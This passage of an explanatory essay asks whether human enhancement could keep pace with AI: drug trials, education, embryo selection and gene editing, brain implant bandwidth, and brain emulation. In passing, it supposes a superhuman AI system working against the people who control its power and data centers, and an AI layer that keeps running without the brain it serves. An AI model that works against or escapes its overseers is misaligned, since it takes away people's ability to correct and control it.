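People could also try to keep up by improving the brain itself. Drugs, training and electrical stimulation act on an adult's existing brain, while genetic methods would alter a child's brain from the start. Researchers often report the results in IQ points. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145. IQ gives a rough idea of how much a treatment changes a person, but it can't measure the gap between people and a machine because it only ranks people against one another.

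### What adults can gain

Stimulants improve cognition only slightly in healthy adults. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about three points, although the trials measured abilities such as recall and attention, and only while the drug was active.

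Even these small gains can disappear when time is short. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. The players played 3,059 fifteen-minute games against a computer. They thought longer about their moves on the drugs and lost more games on time, so their overall results did not improve. Modafinil and methylphenidate improved results only when the researchers excluded games lost on time.

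Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) analyzed 87 publications on working memory training. People improved at the training exercises and at similar tasks, but they did not reason better than control groups that had spent the time on another activity.

The evidence on brain stimulation is mixed. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) found no reliable benefit from a single session of weak direct current through the scalp. Grover and colleagues (2023) reviewed about a hundred studies of alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms, and found modest to moderate improvements. Many of those studies were small, and an improvement on a laboratory task soon after stimulation does not establish a lasting increase in intelligence.

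Education has the best evidence of the four. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised test scores by about one to five points. Some of the data came from changes in the law that kept children in school longer, so clever children choosing to stay doesn't fully explain the result. But schooling may improve particular skills more than general ability, and nobody knows how many extra years would keep adding points.

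Schooling, food and health together have probably done more to make people smarter than any drug. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), a set of lecture notes by the physicist Stephen Hsu, reports that raw test scores rose by as much as 30 points in some cases over about a century. American adults in 1900 had averaged about seven years of school. Average height in Europe rose by almost two standard deviations as nutrition and hygiene improved. Much of this progress came from ending deprivation, so a rich country can't repeat it.

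Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for research on making people smarter, wants far more than this. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He repeatedly says that the numbers in his table comparing possible methods are made up, so they should not be cited as estimates. He dismisses smart drugs and brain training as "weaksauce" without offering data, but the trials support him.

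Benson-Tilsen also explains why large gains should be hard to find. If a simple change to the brain made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. People who study enhancement call this Algernon's law, after "Flowers for Algernon", a story in which a mouse and a man lose the intelligence they gained from surgery. Benson-Tilsen lists several exceptions. For example, a brain that burned more energy might have starved an early human, but the extra energy use would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food.

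Adults could in theory become smarter by having the genes in their brain cells edited. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Editing tools are hard to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA, many cells would never receive the edits, and many of the relevant genes act during childhood. He also considers growing more than 100 million neurons and transplanting them, but nobody knows how to grow good enough neurons or get the brain to use them. He puts most of his hope in changing the genome before birth.

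### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a clinic has to decide which to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. It then calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of thousands of genetic variants:

score = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*g*ₖ

Here *g* is the number of copies of a variant the embryo has (0, 1 or 2), and *w* is the variant's estimated effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Each effect is tiny, but the total predicts part of the variation in IQ between people. That share is called *R*².

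Each embryo gets a random half of each parent's DNA, so siblings differ, but only about half of a population's genetic variance occurs among siblings in the same family. The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo is therefore

gain = *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

where *i*(*n*) is the average of the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos *i*(*n*) is 1.54. With a score that predicts 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points. The same calculation gives these average gains for other cases:

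| Embryos | *R*² = 0.05 | *R*² = 0.10 | *R*² = 0.20 | *R*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Selecting embryos for intelligence has quickly diminishing returns. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, and one IVF cycle typically yields about five embryos.

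The last column matches a table in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), the paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that many later discussions start from. They estimated a gain of 4.2 IQ points from choosing the best of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. Those figures require a genetic score that captures half the variation in IQ, and no such score exists. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of embryo selection alone over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)". Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used the science of 2016 and 2017, estimated that scores based on common variants could add at most about 9 points with the best of ten.

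In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used an existing genetic score that predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. They simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and found an average gain of about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

A couple who select an embryo for IQ can't count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues calculated what would happen if the genetic score improved to explain 15% of the variation in IQ and, together with the parents' IQs, captured everything that genes contribute. An average couple who chose from ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, and the child would have about a one in four chance of scoring below 100.

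They also checked the method on 28 large families with grown children, treating the siblings as if they had been embryos in one batch. They used height, which scores predict much better than IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family's average.

### What the testing companies claim

Parents can already buy predictions of their embryos' IQ. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes two American sellers, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics. Screening can cost up to $50,000, plus thousands for IVF. Companies that screen embryos this way say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies have been born. Those children are too young to show whether the predictions of adult IQ were right.

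When Herasight launched its embryo test in 2025, it claimed that selecting from five embryos would add about 6 IQ points, and selecting from twenty up to 9. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported these figures and largely defended the technology. The author disclosed that he had used Herasight's product on his own embryos and that he wrote the post after the company asked him to write about its research.

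By the formula, Herasight's claim requires a score that predicts 21–23% of the variation in intelligence. That is high, since King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that scores explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. Some of that 18% is no use for choosing an embryo, because it comes from differences between families. Parents with variants associated with long schooling may also have more money and more books, so the score partly predicts the home a child grows up in, which would be the same for all of a couple's embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* (2025) found that this problem is greater for cognitive and educational traits than for other traits.

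The strongest independent case against the technology is geneticist Sasha Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written before Herasight's launch. Gusev compared siblings and estimated the accuracy of the published IQ score at 4.9%, which by the formula gives a gain of about 3.6 points from ten embryos. He estimated that no score of this type could exceed 14%, which would give a gain of 6 points. For comparison, a person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

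Herasight's figure is closer to Gusev's ceiling than it looks, because the company's researchers correct for unreliable tests. Large genetic databases often use a quiz that takes a few minutes. If only 60% of the variation in its results reflects lasting ability, a genetic score that predicts 14% of the variation in results predicts 0.14/0.6, or about 23%, of the variation in ability. The correction is legitimate, since parents care more about ability than about one quiz. So the claim is possible, but Herasight's score would have to be close to the best that such data allow. The company keeps the details of its score secret, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

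Nucleus has drawn harsher criticism. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares its claims to those of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Herasight, a competitor, accuses it of inflating the accuracy of its scores. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics thinks no company's polygenic scores are reliable enough yet for choosing embryos. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, fertility clinics do not offer this screening as standard care.

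Parents who select embryos for other traits as well as IQ will gain less IQ. Karavani and colleagues show that giving equal weight to four unrelated traits halves the gain in each. Selecting for IQ could also increase a child's risk of autism and anorexia, which have some genetic overlap with high intelligence. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that few parents of a valedictorian worry about her slightly higher risk of anorexia. This argument is reasonable for a gain of six points, since the child stays well within the normal range, but it is less convincing for larger gains.

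The United States does not regulate which traits parents may select for. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) says that Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic selection, but that loopholes remain.

### Many generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection would apply to human cells the repeated selection that gives animal breeders large results. A laboratory would make embryos, choose those with the best genetic scores, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, and combine those to make new embryos. Only the last generation would become children, so decades of breeding could fit into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 65 IQ points, and ten rounds at most 130. They assumed a score that predicts 50% of the variation. With a score that predicts 10%, five rounds would add at most about 26 points.

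The missing step is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. In 2016, Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells entirely in a dish. Human eggs have proved much harder to make. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half of the chromosomes. After fertilization, about 9% of the 82 eggs developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and those embryos had abnormal sets of chromosomes. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first birth from lab-made eggs or sperm in the 2030s.

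Benson-Tilsen describes a faster version that would repeat only the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, selecting the best cells each time without making embryos in between. He thinks this could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. If a score predicts one-ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is one-third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. No one has ever had a score that high by chance, so this estimate assumes that the score still predicts IQ far outside the range of the data used to build it.

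He thinks the main obstacle is getting the chemical marks on DNA right. These marks control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need particular patterns of them for an embryo to develop normally. Nobody knows how to produce those patterns reliably in a cell that has spent months in a dish. Errors in the marks could cause a failed pregnancy or a sick child.

Editing an embryo directly would avoid the need for many generations, but it requires knowing which variants cause differences in IQ. Selection can also use variants that predict IQ only because they sit near a causal variant and are usually inherited with it, but editing those would do nothing. In a simple model of Hsu's, each causal edit adds about half an IQ point, so reaching Benson-Tilsen's goal would take about 210 edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of going perfectly, an embryo would have only a 12% chance of getting all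 210 without an error.

Current gene-editing tools are not that reliable. When Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used CRISPR, the best-known tool, to cut a gene in human embryos, about half of the cuts went unrepaired, and cells later lost part or all of the cut chromosome. Newer tools change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They should cause less of this damage, but they can still change the wrong letter or edit only some of an embryo's cells.

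He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, went to prison for three years. He had tried to change a single gene to protect the children from HIV. Britain and many other countries forbid clinics to transfer edited embryos, and in the United States, Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering applications for trials. Public opinion is hostile to selecting embryos for intelligence, but that may change. In three surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that attitudes to IVF were about as negative before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and improved greatly afterwards.

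### A thousand harmful variants

Hsu thinks that existing human variants could be combined into a person far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. In his example, 10,000 variants affect intelligence by equal amounts. The rarer version of each one is harmful and makes up 10% of the copies in the population. If we count one copy of each for simplicity, an average person has 1,000 harmful versions. Chance gives some people more and others fewer, with a standard deviation of

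√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30

Someone with 910 harmful versions is three standard deviations above average. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu places at about six, would have had 820. Great physicists thought his mind was quicker than theirs, yet on this model he still had more than four-fifths of the average number of harmful versions. A person with none would be about 33 standard deviations above average (1,000/30), a nominal IQ of 600. Hsu's own headline figure is about 100 standard deviations, but that calculation leaves out how rare the variants are.

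Breeders have achieved changes of this size. In an experiment that began in the 1890s, they selected maize for high or low oil content for more than a hundred generations, and the two lines ended up 32 of the original population's standard deviations apart. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. Hsu is surely right that a species contains far more potential variation than any one member shows.

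But breeders moved in small steps and could check the plants or animals after each one. Hsu's calculation projects the whole change at once and assumes that the variants' effects simply add up. He has a good argument that they do among living people. Most harmful versions are rare, so any two seldom occur together, and interactions between them make little difference to the total. The argument is much weaker for someone with no harmful versions, because researchers have only measured what each variant does in people who carry about a thousand others. Removing the first hundred might help a great deal and the last hundred hardly at all, and this wouldn't show up in data from people who all have between about 800 and 1,200.

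Side effects depend on why the harmful versions exist. Hsu thinks most are slightly damaging mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, so a person without them might be healthier as well as smarter. If he is wrong and many of them protect against disease or help in other ways, a person with none would lose all those benefits at once. The evidence is mixed. People with high IQs tend to have a lower genetic risk of most psychiatric disorders, which supports Hsu. But breeding chickens for meat and dairy cattle for milk has given them serious health problems.

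An IQ of 600 also has no clear meaning. IQ describes a person's rank among other people, and 190 already corresponds to about one in a billion. No test could distinguish 300 from 600, and no data connect such numbers to anything a person could do. The model makes it plausible that people somewhat more able than von Neumann could exist. The figure of 33 standard deviations comes from counting variants, and nobody knows how much ability it would add.

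### A million von Neumanns

A small rise in average IQ would have its largest effect on the number of exceptional people. If a whole generation gained five points and the spread stayed the same, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1,350 per million to about 3,800. Science might benefit a great deal, since a few people make many of its most important discoveries.

If the more ambitious methods also worked and a country raised a million people as able as von Neumann, they would come closest to a superintelligence in the range of ideas they could understand. They would probably grasp ideas that most experts today can't, and might need months instead of years to understand a machine's thousand-page proof. But if there are thoughts that no human brain can form, a brain made from existing human genetic variants might be unable to form them either.

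They would be far too slow to keep up. The physicist Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was than the student. Even if each step meant thinking ten times as fast, von Neumann would have been only a hundred times as fast as the student. He would have needed about 310 years to work out one token of a language model's output by hand, compared with 31,000 years for the student. His neurons fired no faster than anyone else's, and he still had to explain his ideas to others in words.

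Enhancement might make human work even more expensive compared with AI. Each of the million enhanced people would need food, teachers and about 20 years to grow up, and would probably expect a higher salary than most people. A company that trained one AI system of the same ability could copy it in minutes and then pay only for the computing.

A million brilliant people who controlled the power stations and data centers could probably restrain a system that was better than them at most tasks, if they noticed in time that it was working against them. But they would also be the people best able to build a more powerful system, and companies would presumably offer them a lot of money to do it.

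## Would a brain implant close the gap?

A brain implant would let neurons exchange information with a machine directly, without going through the eyes, voice or hands, but it would not make them fire any faster. Some of the most powerful people in AI think such a connection could let humans keep up with a superintelligence.

### The merge

Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and he has argued ever since that people need a closer connection to AI. According to a 2017 article in The Conversation, he believes that good enough interfaces would make people far more capable by letting them make better use of machine learning. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that he plans to make more implants in 2026 so that humans can keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. She adds that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence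 program, wants to delay having children until implants can augment their intelligence.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario" (quoted in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). He used the word loosely. According to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026), he thought the merge had already begun with phones, social media and search engines. Merging with a phone in this sense is just using a tool. In a hostile account, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) notes that Altman's versions of the merge range from close friendship with a chatbot to uploading.

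Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million, some of it from OpenAI, to build interfaces that exchange far more information with the brain than current ones do. The company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Kurzweil has joined Subsense, which instead wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose.

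The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in April 2026 that people will accept implants for the same reason they accepted smartphones. "Someone you work with will get it first", he said, and the advantages will be hard to compete with. He could be right even if implants did little to close the gap with machines, because workers would be competing with each other.

### How an implant reads and stimulates neurons

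When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain, and the threads connect to a device in the skull. Other groups use small grids of stiff electrodes.

Most trials place the electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. A paralyzed person who tries to move a hand still produces activity there, although the command never reaches the muscles. The researchers ask the person to attempt known movements, and a program called a decoder learns which pattern of activity goes with each. In the simplest decoders, the cursor's speed in each direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates:

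speed = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r* is how often a neuron fires and *w* is a weight that the decoder learned during the attempts. Speech decoders work on the same principle but are more complicated. They estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words. Neuralink calls its product Telepathy, but The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* points out that it can't read people's thoughts or send them to anyone else.

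Electrodes can also send signals into the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. The most successful example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses in the nerve that runs from the ear to the brain. The Economist (2018) reported that more than 300,000 people had one.

Every electrode has to be very close to the neurons it records, so an implant covers little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by a startup with a competing method, says that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph and Merge Labs use ultrasound instead. The sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and show where blood flow is increasing, which happens where neurons are active. Aleph thinks this could record a million separate points, but each point would cover about 86,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Avvenire's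 *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) notes that the signal is also slow, because blood flow takes seconds to respond fully.

Merge Labs hopes to overcome this with proteins that attach to neurons and make the neurons' activity directly visible to ultrasound. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company won't say how it would get these proteins into the brain. It would presumably use gene therapy, but no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

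### What the trials have achieved

About a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Neuralink, whose implant is still experimental, had 21 participants in January and more than 30 by November. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company then got permission to begin a pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence for an application to sell a device.

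The best evidence of everyday use comes from Casey Harrell, a man with the nerve disease ALS whose speech is very hard to understand. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that coordinates speech. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports that he averaged 56 words a minute. In controlled tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary, the system got over 99% of words right. He rated 92% of his sentences at home as accurate or mostly correct.

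Two other trials turned attempted or imagined finger movements into typing. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140 with an implant that decodes speech. The table converts these speeds into bits as it does a typist's, at five characters a word and one bit a character.

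| Person | What the person does | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown University's faster participant | Attempts finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's fastest typists | Imagine finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Casey Harrell | Attempts to speak | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fast typist | Uses an ordinary keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target | Attempts to speak | 140 | 11.7 |

Even the target is only about the speed of ordinary conversation.

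People with implants do better with a cursor. Neuralink measures how quickly and accurately someone can click on squares in a grid. Choosing correctly from 1,024 equally likely squares once a second would be 10 bits per second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's published figures, reports that a participant, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week, while able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10. These are the company's own results, and its test seems to give higher scores than others, since ordinary mouse users reached only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second in the Brainfingers comparison. Still, some paralyzed people can now apparently move a cursor about as well as able-bodied people.

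Musk said in 2024 that implants would exceed the world record for bits per second "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* cites 3.7 bits per second as the best result in a Stanford study from 2017. Nick's score is about three times as high, although the tests may not be comparable. That is rapid progress toward normal human performance, but it provides little evidence about whether implants can take people far beyond it.

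### Two hundred million bits in, ten bits out

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and each produces about 20,000 ten-bit readings a second:

1,024 electrodes × 20,000 readings/s × 10 bits = about 205 million bits/s

Nick uses all this data to control a cursor at about 10 bits per second. Jiang argues that people who expect implants to speed up thought confuse three quantities that they call bandwidth: the signals a device records, the brain states a computer can decode from them, and the content a person forms and confirms as their own.

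Engineers can record more signals by adding electrodes. The number of brain states they can decode grows more slowly, because much of the extra data is noise or repeats what other electrodes pick up. If the noise at each electrode is independent, quadrupling the number of electrodes only halves the typical error.

Decoding more brain states doesn't mean that the person is communicating more. Paradromics advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its implant, about twenty times Nick's score. But the company obtained this figure by playing sounds to sheep and measuring how much their brain activity revealed about what they had heard, so it doesn't measure deliberate communication.

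Similar problems arise when a device decodes words from someone's brain. A word may be active there because the person wants to say it, is reading it, or has just decided not to say it. A better device would detect more words of all three kinds. Either the user or the device would still have to decide which ones count as a statement, and the device might send an insult that the user had suppressed. Jiang therefore thinks that as devices improve, communication will increasingly depend on how quickly people can form and confirm what they mean. Zheng and Meister make the same point half in jest, suggesting that a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as a phone call.

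Predictive software might speed up communication by guessing a whole sentence from the first few decoded words, so that the user only has to approve it. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and typing at 10, so checking a draft could be three or four times as fast as writing it. The gain could be far larger if the user approved a long letter after a glance, but the machine would then do most of the thinking. A person can already approve a chatbot's letter this way with one click, without an implant.

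Harrell's figures suggest that people don't always need more speed. He produced almost 2 million words in 3,800 hours of use, an average of about nine words a minute. He spent some of that time listening, reading or moving the cursor, so the average doesn't measure how fast he thinks. But he evidently spent much of his time not talking, as most people do in conversation.

Jiang still expects large benefits for people with paralysis. A crude implant can distinguish only a few commands, such as left, right and click. A better one can estimate how fast a person wants to move an arm and how hard they want to grip, and can send back a sense of touch that makes a robotic arm easier to control. Better recordings also make a device more reliable, even if it sends no more bits per second. The implant let Harrell work, talk with friends and remind his daughter what his voice used to sound like. A healthy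 person who can already speak and use a mouse would gain much less, and would need brain surgery to get it.

### Can an implant write knowledge into the brain?

Information also has to get into the brain. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already bring information from the internet into people's brains. The eye takes in far more than anyone can use, and the slow part is turning words into knowledge.

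To beat reading, an implant would have to do some of the work of fitting new information into what a person already believes. Suppose it were used to teach someone that a colleague had lied about a contract. The new belief would have to change how far the person trusted the colleague, what they planned to say at the next meeting, and perhaps how they remembered earlier conversations. Each of these depends on connections that differ from brain to brain. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody is close to decoding the brain's "data format" for thoughts and beliefs, and they worry that a partial solution might help AI researchers before it helped anyone build an implant.

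Current input devices avoid the problem because they use the brain's existing pathways. A cochlear implant has about 20 electrodes, and many users need months to understand speech through it. PRIMA, an implant for people losing their central vision, has 378 light-sensitive pixels behind the retina. Holz and colleagues (2025) found that most people who received it could read letters again after a year. Both devices restore a sense, but users still have to learn from what they hear and see, as everyone else does.

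Jiang discusses physical skills, where direct transfer looks especially hard. If an implant copied a pianist's brain activity into a beginner, the pattern would have to fit the beginner's hands, muscles and sense of touch, which differ from the pianist's. Learning to ride a bicycle means making errors, feeling them and correcting them until the brain and body work together. An implant might shorten this process with better feedback, but the learner couldn't skip it.

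*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler et al., 2014) shows how hard it can be for a brain to learn new patterns of activity. Monkeys controlled a cursor with their neurons, and the researchers then changed which activity moved it in which direction. The monkeys adapted within hours if they could reuse their usual patterns in new ways, but struggled when the task required patterns their neurons did not normally produce. Later experiments found that monkeys can learn such patterns with many days of practice.

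Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain. His argument about skills does not rule this out, because facts and ideas don't depend on having the right hands. But nobody has written even a simple new fact into a human brain.

### The advocates' best reply

Jiang acknowledges that people may think faster than they can speak or type. If they do, an implant could read their thoughts before speech or typing slows them down.

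There is some evidence that people think much faster than they can type. In *The rate of inner speech* (1990), Korba asked people to solve problems silently and then write out everything they had thought. Based on the length of these accounts, their silent thinking was equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute, over thirty times as fast as a quick typist. But people may add steps when they explain themselves, and a thought that takes fifty words to explain to a stranger may amount to one small choice for the person having it. The blindfolded cube solvers are also evidence against such fast thinking, since they took in information at about 12 bits per second while their hands were still.

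A thirtyfold gain would be enormous for a person, but a machine could become thousands of times faster. A device would also have to read these condensed thoughts correctly, and the recipient would have to understand the sender's private shorthand.

Other advocates want devices to do part of the thinking. MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* (2026) proposes tiny devices that could eventually act as electronic neurons and add computing power to the brain's networks. The objections about bandwidth apply less directly to this proposal, because the extra processing would happen inside the brain.

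Hampson and colleagues (2018) took a small step in this direction. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, while people with epilepsy did a memory test. Stimulating the region with patterns based on each person's successful attempts then improved memory by about 35%. The device helped people store what they had just seen, but did not hold any memories itself.

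A larger working memory would probably help more than a faster connection. Someone who could hold seventy items in mind instead of seven might see at once how the parts of a long proof fit together, which would bring them closer to a superintelligence in what they can understand as well as in how fast they think. No experiment has come close to this. A device could easily store seventy items, but nobody knows how to make the brain treat them as part of one thought.

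### The slowest part

Even with a perfect connection, the brain would still be slower than the machine, so by Amdahl's law the pair could approach the machine's speed only if the brain did almost none of the work. If the machine alone could finish a task of 1,000 steps in one second, a brain that took a second to approve each step would stretch the job to nearly 17 minutes.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, makes a formal version of this argument about decisions. Let *B* be the brain's processing capacity, *F* the flow of information between brain and machine, and *D* the capacity of the combined system for decisions that are still the person's own. *D* grows with both *B* and *F*, but the brain has to handle everything that flows between the two, so *F* can't exceed *B*:

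*D* = *g*(*B*, *F*) ≤ *g*(*B*, *B*)

The machine's capacity does not appear on the right-hand side, so a better machine can't raise this limit.

The proof depends on Kitamura's assumption that the brain must do any processing that makes a decision the person's own. Clark and Chalmers could reject this, since they hold that a notebook can be part of somebody's mind, and an implant full of electronic neurons would be a stronger candidate. But if we count the device as part of the person, the combined system keeps up because the device does most of the thinking. As the device grows, the brain does a smaller share, and it becomes less clear that the original person is keeping up.

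A 2017 article in The Conversation argued that people may contribute something useful to such systems at first, but that there will be less reason to include them as the machines improve. Human chess players lost their role in teams with computers this way, and a faster link to the computer would not have kept them useful.

Musk compares AI to a new layer on top of the brain's existing ones. The limbic system, an older set of structures involved in emotion, is much less intelligent than the cortex, yet much of the cortex's effort goes to satisfying drives that come from the limbic system. An AI layer might serve the whole brain in the same way, with the slower brain setting goals and the faster AI pursuing them.

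The best case for a hybrid is one where the brain only sets the goals, because then it wouldn't need to be fast. But this removes much of the need for an implant, since a person can state goals through a keyboard. The hard part is making sure the machine pursues those goals, which higher bandwidth doesn't guarantee. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body that had to survive, whereas an AI layer could keep running without the brain it was supposed to serve.

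### Adding more brain tissue

If the brain is the bottleneck, one option is to enlarge it. Kitamura proposes doing this with organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In his model, an organoid's capacity adds to the brain's and has no upper limit. He also assumes that a larger organoid carries a greater risk that the user stops being the same person, so he favors combining a smaller one with a machine. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

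Living brains can connect to such tissue, at least when they are young. Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, where the tissue grew, formed connections and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. An adult human skull has no comparable room. An organoid outside the skull would need an artificial link to the brain, and that link would bring back the bandwidth problem the organoid was meant to solve.

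Kitamura also assumes that AI's abilities grow exponentially. If they doubled ten times from the human level, a person would need 1,023 extra brains' worth of tissue to keep up. That tissue would fill about 1,400 liters and use 20 kilowatts, and someone would also have to work out how to train it.

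## Can a human mind be copied onto a computer?

Whole-brain emulation would run a working copy of someone's brain on a computer, which avoids the problem of adding tissue to a brain. Slow nerves and a small skull would not limit the copy. Nobody has yet done this even for a worm. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Their report updates *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical steps and what each would require.

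### The diary test

Both documents distinguish emulation from simulation, which can use any method that produces the same outputs as a brain when given the same inputs.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might write new entries that the diarist's friends could not tell from real ones. But if someone asked it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent a plausible memory. An emulation would retrieve the real memory, or report that it had none.

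Even a very long diary contains too little information to specify a brain. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for fifty years would produce about 18 million words, or roughly 90 million bits at one bit per character. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so the diary would supply around one bit for every million of them. A model also trained on the writing of millions of other people could fill in much of what people have in common, but it would be least accurate about whatever made the diarist unusual.

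Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation needs at least the wiring, accurate neural activity, the influence of hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. No existing model has all of these.

### From tissue to program

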